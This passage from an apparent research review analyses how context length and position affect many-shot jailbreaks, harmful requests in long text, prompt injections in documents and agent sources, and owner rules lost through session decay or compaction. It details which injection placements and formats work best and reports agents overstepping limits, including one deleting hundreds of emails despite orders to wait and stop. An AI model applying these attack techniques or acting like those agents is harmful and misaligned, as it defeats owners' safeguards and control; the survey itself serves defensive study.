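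The 20 refusals came before the attack, and part of the warning came after it. A newer defence suggests that this difference in position matters a great deal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one example of a refused request to 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2% with it after the final request.

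These prompts were short compared with those in long-context tests, so the language model could probably have reported the refusal at the start if asked, though the researchers did not check. If so, being able to recall the guard did little to make the model refuse. In the simple model above, a guard must halve compliance before better recall can reduce exposure, but the early refusal lowered compliance only from 63.5% to 58.0%. An owner's explicit rule may work better than a single example.

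The defence cut the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero on all four main models, which looks almost too good. Because the added example comes after the user's request, the models may partly be responding to the example. But their scores on harmless benchmarks barely changed, so they evidently still answered ordinary questions.

### Length or demonstrations?

The main 2024 experiments did not separate the number of demonstrations from the length of the prompt. Kim and colleagues separated the two by preparing short, medium and long demonstrations. With these, 128 demonstrations could take up about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, and 128,000 tokens could hold 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. The team used 50 requests that models had refused without demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two of the models when the prompt began by telling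 the model to drop its restrictions.

| Shots | Tokens (approximate) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,000 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 128 | 128,000 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| 512 | 128,000 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| 2,048 | 128,000 | 64.0 | 80.0 |

As the prompt grew longer, the same number of demonstrations went from almost never working against Qwen2.5-7B to almost always working. At full length, adding demonstrations made the attack somewhat weaker. Extra demonstrations at full length didn't help against Llama-3.1-70B either, but longer prompts did not steadily strengthen the attack on that model. Its success rate fell from 68% to 4% as the prompt grew, then rose to 88%.

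Many of the curves were uneven in this way. Under the same adversarial instruction and with medium-length demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% of requests with no demonstrations, 49% with two, 4% with eight and 85% with 512. The researchers describe an early weak point, a decline in compliance, and a rebound near the end of the context window.

These results fit poorly with the in-context-learning account. If the model were learning to comply from the demonstrations, adding more at a fixed length should raise the success rate, and harmful ones should work better than harmless ones. Success should also rise fairly steadily. For several of these models, none of these predictions held. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may instead develop a general tendency to respond, whatever the demonstrations contain.

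One of their smaller experiments may help reconcile the two accounts. They tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before it was trained as an assistant, and found that harmful demonstrations raised attack success but harmless ones did not, as expected if the attack works through in-context learning. The finished assistant resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks. That training may have suppressed learning from harmful examples but left, or even introduced, another weakness that appears in long prompts.

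The choice of models limits what these results can show. They are open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, and an attack that depends on learning from hundreds of examples will have little effect on a model that does this poorly. The largest jumps came at the end of the context window, where a model may handle text badly in general. The Qwen models also needed a special setting to process contexts this long. The source of the demonstrations may matter too. Kim and colleagues took many of theirs from public datasets, while Anthropic generated new ones, and a model may already have learned to resist examples it saw in training.

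The one closed model in the study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, behaved differently. Success rose from 14% with no demonstrations to 46% with four, but was 31% with 512, so length did not drive the increase. Filling the same space with repeats of one harmless example reduced success to 3%, and repeats of one harmful example reduced it to 1%. For this model, having a varied set of harmful demonstrations clearly mattered. That fits the learning account better than the length account, although neither explains the peak at four demonstrations.

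Chen and colleagues looked for signs of learning inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by tracking the models' internal representation of a fixed harmful request as the number of harmful demonstrations grew from one to 16. The representation moved step by step from the region associated with harmful requests towards the region associated with harmless ones. They interpret this as a temporary version of fine-tuning, in which each demonstration acts like a training example.

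The shift is evidence that the context changes how a model represents a request, but the experiment does not fully support the interpretation. The comparison varied only the number of harmful demonstrations, so it cannot rule out an effect of context length. The paper's formula for the shift also divides by the number of demonstrations, so it describes an average effect and does not by itself explain why the attack should get stronger as more are added.

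### Results on newer models

Three of these studies tested the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and got very different results. Kim and colleagues recorded no successes with a plain instruction, at any number of harmful demonstrations from one to 512. Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 48 demonstrations and found between 21% and 46% of replies inappropriate across three sets of harmful questions. Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 63.5%, but gave the number of demonstrations as 32 in one place and 64 in another. A single success rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

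Speaker labels may account for part of the gap. Ackerman and Panickssery also simulated a service that strips the model's official speaker labels from a user's text, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. Inappropriate replies on the three harmful sets fell to 1% or less under this condition, even without extra training. Kim and colleagues used similar substitutes in their demonstrations, the plain labels "User" and "Assistant".

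In the 2024 study, by contrast, changing the labels seemed to make the attack on Anthropic's model more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model was protected partly because it could not make sense of unfamiliar labels, and that larger models would not have this protection. This is the clearest parallel in the many-shot literature to the idea that poor recall protects models by accident.

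Newer and stronger models nevertheless resisted plain many-shot attacks fairly well. Chen and colleagues found success rates of about 10% on HarmBench for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 shots. With 256 shots, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Those two models' rates still rose with the number of shots, but even at 256 shots they were well below the 31% that Anthropic measured on Claude 2.0 with 128 shots, although the two studies used different judges and demonstrations.

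The same models were much weaker against Crescendo, an attack that leads the conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. It succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AdvBench, another public set, it succeeded on 100% for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low many-shot rates don't show that a model is hard to steer with earlier text in general. Many-shot jailbreaking had been public since April 2024, and Anthropic had briefed other developers before that, so companies had time to train against it.

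These many-shot success rates seem to have fallen since Claude 2.0 even though models have become more capable, most likely because safety training and other protections improved faster than the attack did. It is still unclear what happens at the recall levels of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which has near-perfect MRCR scores, came out more than a year after the Gemini 2.5 models, and we can't tell from results on the older models whether its better recall helps the attacker, the defender or neither.

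### Why demonstrations differ from a delayed instruction

Demonstrations set a pattern that affects whatever request comes next, and that request usually comes from the user who wrote them. Unlike a delayed instruction, they give no order and set no condition. They also contain no single sentence that a tester could ask the model to repeat, so compliance given recall has no direct equivalent.

Many-shot attacks also depend less on recall than a single planted instruction does. Suppose a model uses only a share r of the demonstrations, and the rest count as absent. The formula then becomes NLL = C × (rn)^(−α). With the earlier numbers and 256 shots, raising r from 0.45 to 0.80 increases the chance of the target response from 55% to 62%. The same improvement in recall nearly doubled exposure to a lone planted instruction with fixed compliance. The effect is smaller here because hundreds of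 demonstrations carry much the same message, so losing some of them weakens the attack only slightly.

This assumes that the model learns from the whole set instead of looking up the examples closest to the request. Anthropic's experiments mostly support this. For deceptive requests, demonstrations drawn from every other category worked about as well as the usual mixture, even though none closely matched the request. Demonstrations only of discrimination failed, so variety mattered more than number.

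Similarity between the demonstrations and the request still mattered. In most other categories, leaving out demonstrations from the request's own category weakened the attack, and on HarmBench, same-category demonstrations helped most when there were few of them. Better recall could therefore matter more in a short attack, where one close example accounts for much of the effect, than in a long one.

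## Experiments that vary length and placement

Other experiments leave out the demonstrations and keep the request or planted instruction fixed, changing only how much text surrounds it or where in that text it appears. These come closer to testing recall, since models often have more trouble using a sentence when more text surrounds it. But most measure only whether the attack worked, so readers have to infer what the model remembered.

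### A harmful request in harmless text

In November 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, which combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless passages on related topics. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the passages, which were not supposed to contain an answer to the request. The attack is a jailbreak, so the model being tested should refuse the request.

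The researchers scored each response in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of responses without a standard refusal phrase. The attack success rate is stricter, because a classifier must also judge that the response fulfilled the request. If a model ignores the request and discusses the passage instead, its response counts as a non-refusal but not as a success. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

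| Model | Request alone | Request with a long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 |

With only 80 requests, Gemini's rise of about five requests and Mistral's fall of about three are too small to be reliable. Llama's rise is larger, at 28 requests.

Mistral refused less often as the passage grew, but its success rate did not rise. The researchers conclude that the long text got past the model's safety behaviour and also made it worse at carrying out the request. The model may still have been able to recall the request, since Du and colleagues found that length lowers performance even when a model can recite the relevant text word for word.

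The effect also depended on the content of the added text, not only its length. It was much smaller when the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B unrelated web-page code instead of a passage on the same topic. They suggest that a related passage draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, and that the model mostly ignores unrelated text.

### When the request is in the middle

The same team then kept the prompt at about 20,000 tokens and varied where the request appeared in it. As the request moved from the beginning to the end, Llama-3.1-8B steadily refused more often and complied less often.

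Qwen2.5-7B, unusually, both refused and complied least often when the request was between a quarter and half of the way through the text, so many of its responses there must have done neither. The researchers infer that the model missed the request, which would explain both low rates. When the request was at the beginning or the end, Qwen did process it, and the outcome then depended on the model's safety behaviour, which was weaker at the beginning.

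This is the most direct evidence so far that weak recall can protect a model by accident. It also shows why the benefit is hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model detects a request in the middle of the text 40% of the time and complies with 45% of the requests it detects. The attack then succeeds 18% of the time. If a newer version detects every request and complies at the same rate, success rises to 45%. But if the newer version also recognises harm as well as Qwen did when the request was at the end of the text, and complies only 15% of the time, success falls to 15%. In this kind of attack, the harmful request is itself the reason to refuse, so a model that misses the request also misses the reason to refuse it.

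The researchers did not ask Qwen what the request had been, and its answer would have helped to separate the possible explanations. The model may have noticed the request but taken it for part of the passage, or it may have attempted the task and produced something too vague for the classifier to count. The wording around the request also changed with its position, and in the middle it referred to the text on both sides.

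Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, and 20,000 tokens is a short distance by current standards. A model that scores near the maximum on MRCR at a million tokens probably has little accidental protection of this kind left.

As with small chat models, a browser agent running GPT-4o consistently complied more often when the harmful goal came before the page contents and the record of earlier actions than when it came after them. In initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 was more likely to comply with a harmful task inside a long record of tool use than with the same task asked directly.

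### Safety as documents grow

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 risky requests, each paired with a web document on a related subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. The team ran each case twice, placing the request once before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe.

The share of safe cases was lower with the document than without it for every model, falling from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of each fall comes from the scoring, because a case without a document needed only one safe response and a case with a document needed two. If the document had no effect and the two responses were independent, Haiku would drop to about 81% (0.899²), close to its actual score. The other two models would drop only to about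 55%, so the document clearly made their responses less safe. Two responses to the same request tend to agree, so the scoring probably explains less of the fall than this calculation suggests.

To test length separately, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and made shorter versions. The safety rate of the Llama 3.1 models fell continuously as the document grew. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

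Forgetting probably doesn't explain the pattern for GPT-4o, since 500 words is too short for such a model to forget any of it. The subject of the text seems to have mattered more. In another test, the team paired 400 requests with random words, unrelated documents or the original documents, all at the same length. All four models were least safe with the original documents. The type of text made less difference to the Llama 3.1 models than to the GPT-4o models. This is consistent with their different responses to length, but less so with the Carnegie Mellon result, where related text was much more effective against Llama-3.1-8B.

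The length test has a flaw, because the longer versions of a document contained a lower share of text closely related to the safety topic. To shorten a document, the team kept the paragraphs that GPT-4o mini had rated most relevant to that topic. This dilution in the longer versions could have hidden a real effect of length on GPT-4o. The safety rate of the Llama models kept falling despite the dilution, which makes an effect of length on them more credible.

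Adding a prompt that put safety ahead of helpfulness raised the share of safe cases from 13.4% to 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.4% to 95.2% for GPT-4o. This suggests that in most cases the model could still find the request and recognize the problem with it, but did not act on this without a reminder. Some of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to refuse any request, which these results cannot show because every request in the set was risky.

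### Injections in long documents

The attacks described so far came from the user. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The four tasks were reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread, each with 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. The injections were meant to change the result, for instance by getting the model to give the paper a high score or approve the code.

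The most effective handwritten injection across the eight models in the main test posed as a message from someone in authority. It succeeded on all of Llama-3.1-8B's paper reviews and on 82% of GPT-4o's. In another test, of newer models, it succeeded on average 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B. Without any injection, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result in 8% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 10%.

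Attacks may succeed often on long documents for reasons other than length, so Liu and colleagues kept the paper and the injection the same and changed how much of the paper the model received. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B with no defence and with each of two defences. PromptLocate tries to find and remove the injected passage after a detector flags an injection. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the model with extra training to resist injections.

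| Defence | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| PromptLocate | 13 | 19 | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0 | 2 | 78 |

The figures for the full paper are doubtful because they match the averages over all four tasks reported elsewhere in the study. For paper review alone, the study reports 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. Those figures would make the rise steeper, so the conclusion still holds.

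The undefended model followed nearly every injection even in an abstract, so longer text could hardly raise the success rate. Length mainly weakened the defences. On three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, MetaSecAlign 8B had let through at most 1% of attacks. In a full-length paper, the model could evidently still use the planted instruction, but the protection against it did not hold up, which is the reverse of length protecting the model by accident. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal the defence depends on, or may change the relative weight of the user's instruction and the injected one. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

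They also moved the injection within the document, again with Llama-3.1-8B. In code review, success rose from 53% on the first line to 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. The other tasks showed smaller changes or none. In email summaries, for example, success was 62% at the front, 71% in the middle and 70% at the end. With 100 documents per task, only the change in code review is clearly larger than sampling error. The study also reports success rates of both 70% and 97% for the same attack on the undefended model's email summaries, which is another reason not to rely on small gaps.

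None of the four tasks showed a dip in the middle like the one for Qwen2.5. The models may already find a single injected instruction easily wherever it is placed, in which case better recall would add little to this attack.

### Place in a document and step in a task

An agent reads many documents and messages during a task, so an instruction can come early in two senses. It can be near the top of a document, or in a document that the agent opens near the start of the task. Much of the apparent disagreement about the effect of position comes from confusing the two senses.

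Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, varied the step at which an agent met an injection and the injection's position within a single tool response, which is a record with several fields. Their benchmark has 87 tasks, averaging about 16 steps each. Attacks worked better at earlier steps and in later fields.

The advantage of early steps may have little to do with memory. An agent that reads an injection at step 2 of 16 has 14 more steps in which to act on it, compared with two if it reads the injection at step 14. Agents may also finish or fail before they reach a late injection.

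Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, removed the second of these problems by counting only the attempts in which the agent had read the injected text. To test reading order, they used one task with four sources, wrote a version of the task instructions for each of the 24 possible orders, and ran GPT-5.4 a total of 1,440 times. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of attempts when the agent read the injected source first, 3.5% when it read it second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order made no clear difference. However, the success rates were so low, and the sequence so short, that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

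Position within a source had a somewhat larger effect. In a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of the injections at the end of a source and 39.5% of those at the start. In office workflows, GPT-5.4 followed 5.7% of those at the end and 2.3% of those at the start. In coding tasks, the same model's rates were nearly the same, at 13.0% for the end and 12.6% for the start.

The type of source mattered more than either kind of position. In cases where the agent had read the text, GPT-5.4 obeyed the same instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. This fits the view that perceived authority determines whether a model obeys, because people put instructions for contributors in README files but seldom in data files.

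Day and colleagues found that the most effective position for an injection in a file depends on how the injection is formatted. They placed injections at the beginning, middle or end of README files in ten code repositories and ran gpt-oss-120b. The agent opened the file in roughly 75–86% of sessions, wherever the injection was. When the injection was plain text, the agent then obeyed it 8% of the time at the beginning, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When the injection imitated the formatting of a system message, the rates were 6%, 7% and 20%.

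Day and colleagues suggest that by the end of a README, the agent has come to treat everything in it as description, including a plain order. The imitation formatting changes how the agent reads the order, and the agent's written reasoning referred to the text as system instructions. Poor recall of late text probably doesn't explain the first pattern, since changing the format was enough to reverse it.

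The rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect. In the same team's modularity tests, which also put a plain injection at the top of the README, the agent obeyed it roughly four to six times as often. The larger set of repositories may explain some of this gap but probably not all of it, because the team's test of an owner's security rule used only ten repositories and also gave a much higher rate without the rule.

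The table sorts these results by what the researchers moved.

| Study | What moved | Where the attack worked best |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* | The user's harmful request, within the prompt | Beginning |
| Liu and colleagues | An injection within a document | Middle or end, clearly so only in code review |
| Mou and colleagues | An injection within a tool response | Last field |
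| Guo and colleagues | An injection within a source | End, except in coding |
| Day and colleagues | A plain injection within a README | Beginning |
| Day and colleagues | An injection that imitates a system message, within a README | End |
| Mou and colleagues | The step at which the agent meets the injection | Earliest step |
| Guo and colleagues | The order in which the agent reads its sources | No clear difference |

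Harmful requests from a user worked best at the beginning, while most injections within a document worked best near the end. Both results could follow from models giving more weight to recent text. A plainly harmful request would gain nothing from the extra weight, because the model would also be more likely to detect the harm and refuse. An injection that passes for a routine note would gain from it, because nothing in the note prompts a refusal. Lu and colleagues describe two cases that fit this explanation for harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each complied with a harmful request that came before the document and responded safely when it came after.

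If this explanation is right, better recall of early text would help a model refuse an openly harmful request at the start of a long prompt, but would also make it more likely to follow a disguised instruction placed there. None of these studies tested that prediction.

### Longer tasks and ignored instructions

More text did not always help the attacker. Guo and colleagues compared coding jobs with different numbers of tasks. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the injections it read when the job had one task, 12.2% when it had two or three, and 10.7% when it had four or five. A longer job may keep an agent more focused on its assigned work, or make it more likely to lose track of the planted text among other files. The jobs differed in content as well as length, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across 15 files from the original repositories, file length had no significant relationship with attack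 success.

The same study also classified the failed attacks. When GPT-4o read an injection and the attack failed, it had ignored the text in 81.3% of cases, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored the text in 66.8% of its failures and refused in the other 33.2%. A model has to recall an instruction to refuse it, so poor recall cannot explain GPT-5.4's refusals, which were about a third of its failures. The ignored cases could reflect either poor recall or low compliance.

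Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two in *LongSafety*, which shares its title with the study by Lu and colleagues. Their benchmark, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on long texts that involve harmful material or harmful requests. Most questions have four options, which correspond to misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the harm but responding unsafely, and noticing the harm and responding safely.

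Llama-3.1-8B chose an option that showed awareness of the harm in 63.0% of cases and the safe response in 43.2%, so in about 20% of cases it showed awareness but responded unsafely. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on safe responses to long inputs. The table shows how awareness of harm and safe responses changed in two of them. The last column gives safe responses as a share of the cases in which the model showed awareness.

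| Model | Noticed the harm (%) | Responded safely (%) | Safe when it noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 63.0 | 43.2 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 72.4 | 50.6 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 70.5 | 51.4 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 76.3 | 66.5 | 87 |

Llama improved almost entirely by detecting more. Qwen also detected somewhat more, but most of its gain came from responding better to what it detected. So the same training data can improve different abilities in different models, and a rise in overall safety does not show which ability changed.

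Multiple choice makes the first step easier than it would be in real use, because one of the options already points to the harm. The benchmark is also a poor test of length, because its texts averaged only about 42,000 tokens. For many of them, raising the input limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens just restored material that the researchers had cut from the middle. The higher limit increased the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B from 43.2 to 49.3 and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 48.8 to 43.7.

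### Small models and immediate orders

Most of the controlled results on length and position come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. These models may have weak recall, weak safety training or both, and a stronger model could differ in either respect. Mou and colleagues noticed that injections affected Qwen3-4B less than they affected larger models, and attribute this to its poorer ability to follow instructions. That protection would also be accidental, but it would come from low compliance rather than poor recall. Qwen3-4B completed only about 40% of its legitimate tasks.

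Results on recent models varied widely. With the same fixed injection, Guo and colleagues recorded success rates between zero and 2.6% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in all three of their settings. Rates this low leave little room for position to make a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% of the injections it read in coding tasks and 65.3% in office workflows. Liu and colleagues reached 61% on GPT-5.6 with a different injection, which asked for a favourable judgement and claimed to come from someone in charge. Guo and colleagues' injection asked the agent to take an action such as deleting a file or transferring money. The first kind may be much harder for the model to recognise as an attack.

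These experiments also rarely tested a real delay. Liu and colleagues gave the model the whole document at once, looked for the effect in its next response, and explicitly left delayed execution out of their study. Day and colleagues injected an instruction for the agent to act immediately. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, the user's request could be 20,000 tokens away from the response, but the model did not have to wait for a separate trigger or remember the request while doing other work.

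In Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment, injections delayed by just one turn succeeded about seven times as often as immediate ones. The success rates and best positions for immediate instructions may therefore be a poor guide to those for delayed instructions.

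## Tests of whether early rules last through a long session

An owner's safety rules also appear early in the session, so an agent that loses track of them loses the protection they provide. This is why exposure to delayed instructions might rise and then fall as recall improves. The amount of protection an agent can lose this way depends on how well the rules last through a session that may run for hours.

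### Prohibitions and requirements

In the most detailed test, Gamage (April 2026) compared prohibitions, which tell a model what not to do, with requirements, which tell it what to do. The study included 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the model helped to debug a web application and, at the second turn, read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required the model to begin every reply with a status label, end it with an audit tag and include an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

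Each trial belonged to one of three arms. The first added no material to the conversation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third added 20 descriptions of roughly the same length but without the cloud content, to test whether length alone had an effect. Most combinations of model, arm and depth had 30 trials.

When no material was added, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number in every trial at every turn tested. The table shows the percentage of trials without added material in which three models obeyed each rule, first at turn 5 and then at turn 25.

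| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100, 100 | 37, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Begin with the status label | 100, 100 | 57, 100 | 100, 100 |
| End with the audit tag | 100, 100 | 43, 87 | 47, 33 |
| No bullet points | 73, 20 | 77, 63 | 60, 10 |
| No code blocks | 100, 53 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 |
| No headers | 100, 87 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
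| No first person | 100, 97 | 100, 97 | 100, 93 |
| No "however" | 100, 100 | 100, 97 | 100, 100 |

A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, barely changed. It broke no rule in this arm and used bullet points in only two of 185 trials with the added tool descriptions. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a reply broke any rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in nearly every trial even at turn 5, so their compliance could hardly fall further.

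Most of the decline in compliance with prohibitions comes from the ban on bullet points, and compliance with most other prohibitions stayed close to 100%. Qwen 3.5 failed one of its requirements more than half the time at every depth, and Nemotron followed its requirements more often as the conversation went on. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than "prohibitions fade and requirements hold".

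Habit may explain part of the pattern. Models tend to use bullet points when a user asks for a structured report, but they can easily avoid "however". *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that compliance was about nine points lower for rules that went against how a model writes code by default. Instructions to use something also seemed easier to follow than instructions to avoid something.

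The model may also be copying its own earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number gives it another example to follow, and each reply with bullet points gives it an example of breaking the rule. Gamage thinks the main cause is that accumulating text draws the model's attention away from the policy, but accepts that the experiment cannot rule out copying.

The third arm, which used length-matched padding, covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and neither model has rule-by-rule results. Gamage attributes 62% and 100% of their added failures to the content of the tool descriptions rather than their length.

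It is also unclear whether the models forgot the rules. Even the longest conversations had only about 35,000 tokens, and Gamage did not ask the models to restate the rules. The paper presents the rules as instructions from the operator's system prompt, but the models read them in a file. Rules in a real system prompt might last longer. All eight rules concerned formatting. Gamage expects a ban on revealing passwords to weaken in the same way but did not test one, and safety training may reinforce such a ban.

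### Could a planted instruction outlast the ban against it?

A planted instruction of the form "when X happens, do Y" is a requirement. If requirements last longer than prohibitions, it could still take effect after the model has stopped applying the prohibition meant to block it. This is only an inference from Gamage's results, because no trial included a planted instruction or a trigger.

A good reason to doubt this is that Gamage's requirements applied to every reply, so the model kept applying them, while a delayed instruction has no effect on the output until its trigger arrives. The same delay may explain why bans outlasted end-of-response actions in Mittal's single prompts. Mittal suggests that a ban on commas stays active because it applies to every word the model writes, while the model must add a closing phrase after writing hundreds of words about something else. However, Mittal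 used only six prompts per type of rule, and the drop for closing phrases ranged from 17 points in two models to 50 in the third.

### Rules that a model recalls but breaks

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models that failed to follow a rule could still state it. They gave each of seven models a single rule to follow throughout a conversation, such as a word limit or a persona, and continued for up to 12 turns without repeating it. When a model failed, they asked it to state the rule in a copy of the same conversation. The models failed in 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those (88.6%) they could still state the rule correctly.

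Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the share was similar with its failures excluded, at 84.4%. In a follow-up with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns, the models recalled every numerical rule at turn 50 but complied with only 79% of them. All the failures involved counting within the response, so the task itself may have been too hard.

These figures need some caution because one table gives GPT-5.4-mini an overall score of 98.4%, while its scores by type of rule in another average 89%. A response also counted as a failure if it kept the rule but did not properly answer the user's latest request. Still, the main finding agrees with Kruthof's on research proposals, so better recall would probably prevent only a small share of failures while a rule is still in the context.

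### When a summary drops the rule

Compaction replaces the session's history with a summary. If the summary omits a rule, even a model with perfect recall can no longer find it in the context.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a statement that Willison quoted, Yue said the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction. Compaction can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also kept going despite several new orders to stop.

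Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

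Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models and nine tasks, in 1,323 runs. Each session included a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request to break that rule. No model broke a rule while it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did in 59%. Each model had only 27 runs per condition, so the rates for individual models are rough.

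The loss of the rule explains these results better than the length of the session. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. After compaction, violations of company-specific rules rose the most, by 50 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a private key, rose by only 6 points, probably because models tend to respect these norms without being told.

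Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran 1,800 simulations with five models in 16 areas of work, such as email, refunds and databases. To test compaction, they controlled which rules the summary contained. Agents crossed their limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none when it kept them or when the full history remained. Each condition had 100 runs.

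The 87% figure comes from four areas of work in which violations were especially common. Across ten areas, agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the rules were removed, and the rate again fell to zero when the rules were restored. In an earlier experiment with six other areas, agents broke the rules in 9% of 300 runs even with the rules in view, so keeping a rule there does not guarantee that the agent obeys it. Because Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, their rates measure how much the agents depended on the rules, not how often real summaries leave them out.

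### How often summaries lose rules, and which ones

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long conversations of three types and found that the summaries and other shortened histories kept 17% of them on average. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries, the figure ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of conversation. But the team built many of the conversations by joining separate ones. In one set, each conversation combined about 128, so a model could reasonably conclude that a rule from the first no longer applied. The team also tested 126 real rules from software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

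Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found far smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions. Of the 269 instructions users gave before a compaction, the next summary kept 81%. Summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a summariser keeps what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing which folder it should not touch.

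The losses also build up. In another of their tests, agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary drew on the one before. But the agents that cheated had begun cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain when it began.

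These results give some further support to the idea that a planted instruction could outlast a ban. If an attacker's instruction looks like part of the task, a summary might keep it and drop the owner's ban. But a delayed instruction such as "when X happens, do Y" may look more like an instruction about how to work, which summaries often drop. Some systems also delete old tool outputs, where many injections arrive, before they summarise. None of these studies compared the survival of a planted instruction and a ban in the same session.

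Chen found that an attacker can make the summary less likely to keep a rule by placing text in material the agent reads. More effective versions of this attack led to violations in all three models tested, including one that had resisted the first attempt.

### Restating and pinning rules

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules during the session. Gamage recommends repeating them by about turn 7 for Qwen 3.5 and turn 10 for Mistral Large 3, before compliance with the bullet-point ban falls below half. Gamage says this restores compliance but reports no trial of it.

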